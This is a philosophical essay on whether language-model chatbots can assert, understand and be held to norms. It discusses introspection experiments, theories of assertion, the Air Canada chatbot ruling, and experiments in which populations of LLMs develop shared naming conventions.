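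The 20% detection rate shows that the ability is unreliable, but the lack of false alarms suggests that it is real. If a model had only learned how people talk about their thoughts, its reports wouldn't depend on whether Lindsey had planted a concept. The more capable models he tested generally did better, so higher rates are probably possible. The test has no exact counterpart in people, because nobody can plant a chosen concept in a brain so precisely.

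Another of Lindsey's experiments tests more directly whether a model can answer for what it has said. He put an odd word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually apologised and called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier internal state, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it. So its answer depended on its earlier internal state as well as on whether the word suited the conversation.

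This resembles Ginsborg's girl, who takes "42" to fit what she has said so far. The model seems to compare a word with what it was about to say, which is a very simple way of telling its own words from someone else's. The model can be fooled, and so can people. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In many of the trials where they missed the swap, they explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

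These results show that people can report poorly on their own minds, yet people still understand what they say, so poor reports are a weak argument against understanding. The argument is stronger if, as Frost thinks, a thinker must be exercising a capacity to know, and if knowers can normally tell what their own judgments rest on. Adults often can tell. For example, someone who says she knows the shop is shut because she has just walked past it is usually right about why she believes it.

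### Muhammad questions Claude

*From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) applies Brandom's standard to a single conversation. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It answered that adults should be free to choose, and that AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort" but also carry risks, so regulation was better than a ban.

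Muhammad then asked the model to reconsider in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model agreed that companies may exploit lonely people, but still opposed a ban and pointed out that governments regulate social media instead of banning it. Muhammad objects that if companies manipulate users, the appeal to free choice is much weaker, and the model never revised it. This is a fair criticism of the argument, but many people who accept all of Muhammad's terms also oppose a ban, so the model's answer isn't a sign that it missed what the words imply.

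Muhammad's last question asked the model to suppose that long-term studies had found that AI companions make users more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. The model said this would contradict the benefits it had claimed, and that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. Muhammad thinks the model described changing its mind without doing so, because it never said that its claim about comfort had been false. This seems too strict, since the studies were hypothetical and a careful person would also answer that they would have to think again if studies found this.

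Some independent evidence suggests that models hedge too much. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by other people and 75 by models that included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models used about twice as many phrases that sound uncertain without specifying what is uncertain. On Brandom's view, such hedging makes it hard to tell what a speaker has committed herself to, and so to hold her to it.

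Muhammad considers the objection that many people would respond to his questions just as Claude did. He replies that people take part in a practice that can correct them later. If Ann concedes a point today, Ben can remind her of it next week, and she will have to stand by it or explain why she no longer does. Muhammad is right that this matters more than how well anyone does in a short exchange. But his conversation ended after three questions, so it couldn't show whether Claude would have stood by its concession. A fourth question that relied on the old claim about comfort would have begun to test this.

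## Whether being treated as a speaker can make a system one

On the social-practice view, norms of thought come from members of a community treating one another as answerable for what they say. If Ann concedes a point today, Ben can hold her to it next week because they both belong to such a community. So perhaps people could bring a chatbot under those norms just by treating it as a member. But if treatment is all it takes, it is hard to see how a community could be wrong to admit a chatbot or to turn one away.

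### A horse as consul

Some statuses exist only because people recognise them. A woman is married because her community counts her as married, and examining her body would not reveal it. If being committed to a claim is a status of this kind, nobody should expect to find it in a model's parameters. People would give the model this status by relying on what it says, asking for its reasons and holding it to its statements.

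*Alone Together* (Beran 2026) offers some support for this argument. Beran repeatedly asked ChatGPT for songs with a mood he calls "melancholic euphoria", and its suggestions mostly missed the point. Friends can misunderstand such a vague phrase too, but they trust each other to mean something by it and keep trying to understand. Beran suggests that what is missing from his chats may lie in people's attitudes to chatbots and relations with them, rather than in the chatbots.

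Other people's attitudes can't give something abilities it lacks, though. The Roman historian Suetonius reports a rumour that the emperor Caligula planned to make his horse a consul. Caligula could have forced everyone to call the horse a consul, but it still couldn't have presided over the Senate. A full member of Brandom's community must keep score on others as well as have them keep score on her, and nobody can do a horse's scorekeeping for it.

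*Asymmetric Communication* holds that human scorekeepers confer standing, and that a model could not earn it however capable it became. On this view, people decide whether an output is correct and bear the consequences of relying on it, and an output that nobody reads has no standing. This is a fair description of how people use chatbots now. But if abilities never earn standing, the theory needs another explanation of why people are right to confer it on children and would be wrong to confer it on horses.

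### Refusing and granting wrongly

In 1854 the Supreme Court of California overturned George Hall's murder conviction. The case against him had relied on Chinese witnesses, and the court held that state law barred them from testifying against a white man. The witnesses had still made claims at the trial, and they could have defended them under questioning, so official treatment alone does not determine who is a speaker.

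Brandom can agree, because he ties a person's standing to how others *should* treat her, which may differ from how they do. Early in *Making It Explicit*, he asks what would have to be true of dolphins, gaseous extraterrestrials or digital computers for people to count them correctly among "us". He wants the answer to depend on what a being can do, whatever its origin or material. Kublikowski (2025), in *What Is Distinctive About Human Intelligence in the Context of Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that our origins and biology are fundamental because they set the range of what we can do. But if origins matter for that reason, they are only evidence about a being's abilities, which still decide the question.

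A better reply for someone who wants to exclude chatbots is that the Chinese witnesses were already speakers when the court refused them, because their families and neighbours had always held them to their word. A chatbot that everyone refused to treat as a speaker would have no such community. On Brandom's account, its abilities alone would not amount to commitments, so the refusal wouldn't deny it a status it already had.

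The refusal could still be arbitrary, as when a chess club turns away a strong player because of his surname. A chess club may not owe anyone an explanation, but a community whose members live by giving and asking for reasons can hardly refuse to give reasons for its own decisions about membership. If the community cares about what its members can do, "it's made of silicon" is a poor reason to exclude a system.

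A community can also grant membership wrongly. Suppose a family decides that a talking doll has promised to keep a secret. The family then has to remember the promise for the doll, decide whether the doll has broken it and apologise on its behalf. If people have to do everything that membership requires of a candidate, the community was wrong to admit it.

### A wrong answer about Australia

A chatbot that prints "The capital of France is Paris" has produced a true sentence. A user can rely on it and infer from it that Lyon isn't the capital. Philosophers disagree about whether the chatbot has *asserted* it, meaning that it has put the sentence forward as true and is answerable for it. The disagreement is easier to see when the sentence is false. Suppose a traveller loses her passport in Australia and asks a chatbot for the capital so that she can go to her embassy. It prints "Sydney" instead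 of "Canberra", and she books a flight to the wrong city.

On one account, a chatbot asserts by proxy. A spokeswoman who reads out a company's statement commits the company, not herself, and a chatbot might speak for a company or a user in the same way.

Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne instead compare chatbots with small children and call what both do *proto-assertion*. A two-year-old who says "doggy" is doing something like asserting, even though she can't yet defend what she says. On this account, assertion develops by degrees, and chatbots are partway there.

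Fintan Mallory explains talk with chatbots as make-believe. People can learn facts through a pretence. For example, someone who hears that the city of Lecce is on the heel of Italy's boot can learn where Lecce is without believing that Italy is a boot. Likewise, users can pretend that a chatbot is telling them things and learn facts from its output.

Sambrotta proposes that chatbots perform "degenerate speech acts". The British philosopher J. L. Austin observed that some acts we perform with words fail if the conditions aren't right. For example, someone without the authority to marry a couple can't marry them by reading out the service. Sambrotta thinks a chatbot's answer copies the form of an assertion but fails in a similar way, because there is no agent who can take on the commitment an assertion involves.

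In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. A system's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may enable it to meet that one, but Butlin and Viebahn think it still fails the second. They also allow that people can use AI systems to produce proxy assertions.

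The accounts give different answers about the traveller's case:

| Account | Who must withdraw "Sydney"? | Can anyone sanction the chatbot itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The company or user it speaks for | No, only the company or user |
| Proto-assertion | The chatbot, so far as it is able | To a limited degree, like a small child |
| Make-believe | Only the character in the pretence | Only within the pretence |
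| Degenerate speech act | Nobody, since nobody made the claim | No |
| Butlin and Viebahn | Nobody, unless the chatbot was someone's proxy | No, if it is like current models |

### Who pays for the mistake

A tribunal in British Columbia decided a similar case in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the airline's bereavement discount later. The airline's rules didn't allow this. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

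The proxy account fits this case well. It fits less well when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about Australia, since the developer may warn users not to rely on its answers and the user is the one asking. Sambrotta rejects the account, arguing that in ordinary chats no identifiable person or company takes responsibility for the claim. This is a good reason to limit the account, but not to abandon it. If the traveller has a chatbot draft a letter to her insurer, then signs and sends it, the claims in the letter are hers.

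Make-believe explains how people can use a chatbot's output without believing that it has a mind. But Moffatt wanted to know the airline's rules, and he spent money based on its chatbot's answer. He wasn't pretending that the chatbot was telling him the rules. Mallory's account could allow people to pretend without noticing, but if nobody notices the pretence and errors cause real losses, it is hard to distinguish from ordinary reliance on what someone says.

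Sambrotta also rejects proto-assertion, but he relies again on his doubtful claim that models learn only statistical norms. A more serious objection to the comparison with a child is that a corrected chatbot may give the next traveller the same wrong answer, whereas a mother who corrects "doggy" expects her daughter to do better next week. The chatbot's developers may train a better model later, but that is closer to creating a new learner than to teaching the same one.

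The label "degenerate speech act" is tidy but does little to explain what goes wrong in the traveller's case. A couple whose wedding was invalid have to marry again, but nothing has to be redone after a degenerate but true answer about Paris, because the user already has what she wanted. Sambrotta's category also has to cover the chatbot's apology, so a chatbot that prints "Sorry, it's Canberra" hasn't withdrawn anything either. That follows from his view, but it makes his claim depend entirely on whether a chatbot can have commitments, which is the point in dispute.

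Butlin and Viebahn's second requirement is more useful because it concerns something people could change. If the travel company blocks all questions about capitals after the mistake, that is like locking the festival gate, because the chatbot cannot break the ban. If the company instead tells the chatbot to stop answering such questions until it has checked a source, the chatbot could obey or disobey, and disobeying would break a rule imposed because of its earlier mistake. That is much closer to what Brandom calls an internal sanction.

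The traveller could do something similar by saying, "From now on, give me a source for every fact." In many systems the restriction would end with the conversation, but a system with lasting memory could apply it in later ones. A follower of Dretske might reply that a sanction has to frustrate some purpose of the one sanctioned. On that view, the restriction would count as a sanction only if the chatbot wanted the traveller's trust or something else it had lost.

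### Does the answer depend on the theory?

Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* attributes much of this debate to treating one theory's requirements as requirements for language as such. For example, the philosopher Paul Grice held that a speaker means something only if she intends her audience to respond in a certain way partly because they recognise that intention. Making this a condition of using language excludes chatbots before anyone looks at what they do. It may also exclude a two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want". Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) also traces disputes about these models to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition.

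Leighton therefore starts from the rival theories' shared view that people use language to coordinate, which they do by taking up what others say, repairing misunderstandings and correcting mistakes. In his example, a user asks a chatbot what Paris is known for and gets an answer about the Eiffel Tower. The user explains that he meant Paris, Texas, and the chatbot apologises and describes that town instead. Leighton says the chatbot makes a real contribution to a linguistic practice, whichever theory of meaning is right. Whether its sentences are about Paris in some fuller sense depends on the theory.

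This is a sensible way to avoid arguing about the word "speak". But the traveller still needs to know who is answerable for "Sydney", and Leighton answers that himself rather than leaving it to the theories. He distinguishes *norm-sensitivity*, adjusting what one says to fit norms, from *norm-responsibility*, recognising that the norms bind one and taking responsibility for one's commitments. He says that language models have the first and entirely lack the second, so responsibility falls on the people who develop, deploy and use them.

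Leighton's main evidence is that a chatbot may accept a correction about Australia's capital and then repeat the mistake in a new conversation. Lasting memory alone would not change his mind, because he thinks a system could retrieve its earlier statement without treating it as its own. The system would also have to defend or retract that statement when it conflicted with a later one. That standard is reasonable, and a future system might meet it. Yet Leighton also calls the gap conceptual and says better training won't close it, while limiting his analysis to current systems. If the gap lies in how current systems treat their earlier claims, then testing is the way to find out whether a later system has closed it.

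He also assumes that responsibility requires self-consciousness. Some theories include this requirement and others don't, so his answer about responsibility depends on choosing between theories, which he hoped to avoid.

### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT understands, knows, believes, wants and intends things, and that no special category is needed. On their view, it doesn't need anyone to admit it to a community first, so a community that refused to recognise it as a speaker would be mistaken about what it already is.

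"Going Whole Hog", by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, starts from plain observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from a theory of mind or a model's workings. It then relies on connections between mental capacities: if ChatGPT answers a question, it knows something; if it knows something, it believes it; and if it acts, it has intentions. The paper rejects arguments such as "it just predicts words" as the "Just an X" fallacy, since a person's brain is also just cells exchanging signals. It leaves consciousness out of the argument. To the objection that chatbots invent facts and reason badly, it replies that people do too.

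A critic can question the first observation. A pocket calculator also "answers" when someone enters 68 + 57, but few people think it knows the sum. Cappelen and Dever can reply that the calculator lacks the other capacities that normally go with answering. That seems right, but then the word "answers" isn't enough to support the argument. We have to check whether a chatbot has those capacities, and tests of whether models keep to their claims and plans have given mixed results.

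*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional theories have built-in assumptions about human beings, but argues that they leave important questions unexplored. In one of its examples, Dr. X accidentally says something without meaning it. Such slips show that words can have a meaning even when the speaker doesn't mean it. So even if a chatbot's sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is meaningful and false, we need a further reason to say that the chatbot meant it.

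*Reflecting on Language and Cognition in Large Language Models* takes a more cautious approach and asks when it is reasonable for people to think of a model as understanding. The answer can vary with the purpose. It may be reasonable to assume a chatbot "knows" the capital of France when predicting its answers, much as a chess player predicts a computer's moves from what it "wants", but unreasonable to accept the chatbot's promise to pay for a flight.

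Full attribution would also make less practical difference than Air Canada seems to have hoped. Companies often have to pay for mistakes their employees make at work, even though employees are speakers. Even if the airline's chatbot had been a full speaker and had owed Moffatt a retraction, the airline could still have owed him the money.

### Twenty-four copies and ten letters

The witnesses whom the California court refused to hear already had their own community. If language models could form one, they might not need people to admit them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether groups of models could at least develop shared conventions.

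Each group usually consisted of 24 copies of one model. In every interaction, the program paired two copies at random and asked each to choose a "name" from a list of ten letters. If they chose the same letter, both gained 100 points; if not, both lost 50. Each copy could see a record of its last five interactions, including its partners' choices. Its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group or offer any reward for agreement across the group.

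At first the copies rarely matched. But in groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3, all the copies were using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of an older model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 copies also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

The groups developed preferences that their members didn't have at first. A copy of Llama 3.1 with no history, offered only Q and M, chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. By its third interaction, it chose M about 56% of the time, because the model reacted differently to equivalent histories of the two letters. These small differences built up until groups tended to settle on M.

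Ashery and colleagues also added copies that always used the rival letter. The share of these copies needed to make the rest switch ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Groups of Llama 3.1 that initially agreed on Q switched to M without any such copies.

### Is the shared letter a norm?

The paper describes conventions as arbitrary patterns of behaviour that a group shares, and the models certainly have conventions in that sense. But a shared pattern is only a regularity. The letter would be a norm only if a copy that chose a different one were making a mistake.

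The partners lose points for failing to match, and the penalty doesn't mark either copy as wrong. If everyone in a group uses M and then one copy chooses Q, both partners lose 50 points, so the copy that kept to the convention loses as much as the one that broke it.

The models' reactions also support this. In the two-letter tests of Llama 3.1, a copy whose first choice didn't match its partner's switched to the other letter about 97% of the time. But the three-year-olds who saw Max play the game wrongly objected to his move and didn't start tipping the board themselves. When the groups of Llama 3.1 drifted from Q to M, none of the copies behaved as if the first ones to use M had done anything wrong.

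These conventions are therefore regularities, but their origin doesn't prevent them from becoming norms. Driving on the right is just as arbitrary, and it became a norm when people began to blame drivers who kept to the left. The models would need to do something similar, such as correcting a copy that used the wrong letter and accepting correction when they used it themselves.

*Asymmetric Communication* also denies that the shared letters are norms, but for a different reason. It holds that patterns among machines count as norms only if human beings take them up at some stage. Without that, machines would have no norms even if they corrected one another and gave reasons for doing so. Yet the first human community had no outside audience to take up its practices. If people could create norms without one, the theory has to explain why machines couldn't. Answering that they are machines would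 draw the line by origin and material, which Brandom wanted to avoid.

In a further experiment, a third copy could watch two others play with none of its own points at stake. One player would announce that it was going to use the group's letter and then choose a different one. The result would be interesting if the watcher blamed only that player, and accepted the same choice from a player who had announced a different game. Researchers would also have to show the same scene to a model with no history in the group, because models have read many complaints about people who break rules and might reproduce one.

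Even if the watcher passed, the rule about letters would be more like a rule about how to greet people than a norm of thought. Choosing M doesn't imply anything or rule out any claim about the world, and if the whole group agrees on M, it can't be wrong. To get closer to a norm of thought, the copies would need words like "red" and "green", which exclude each other, and something to look at that could show that the whole group was wrong.
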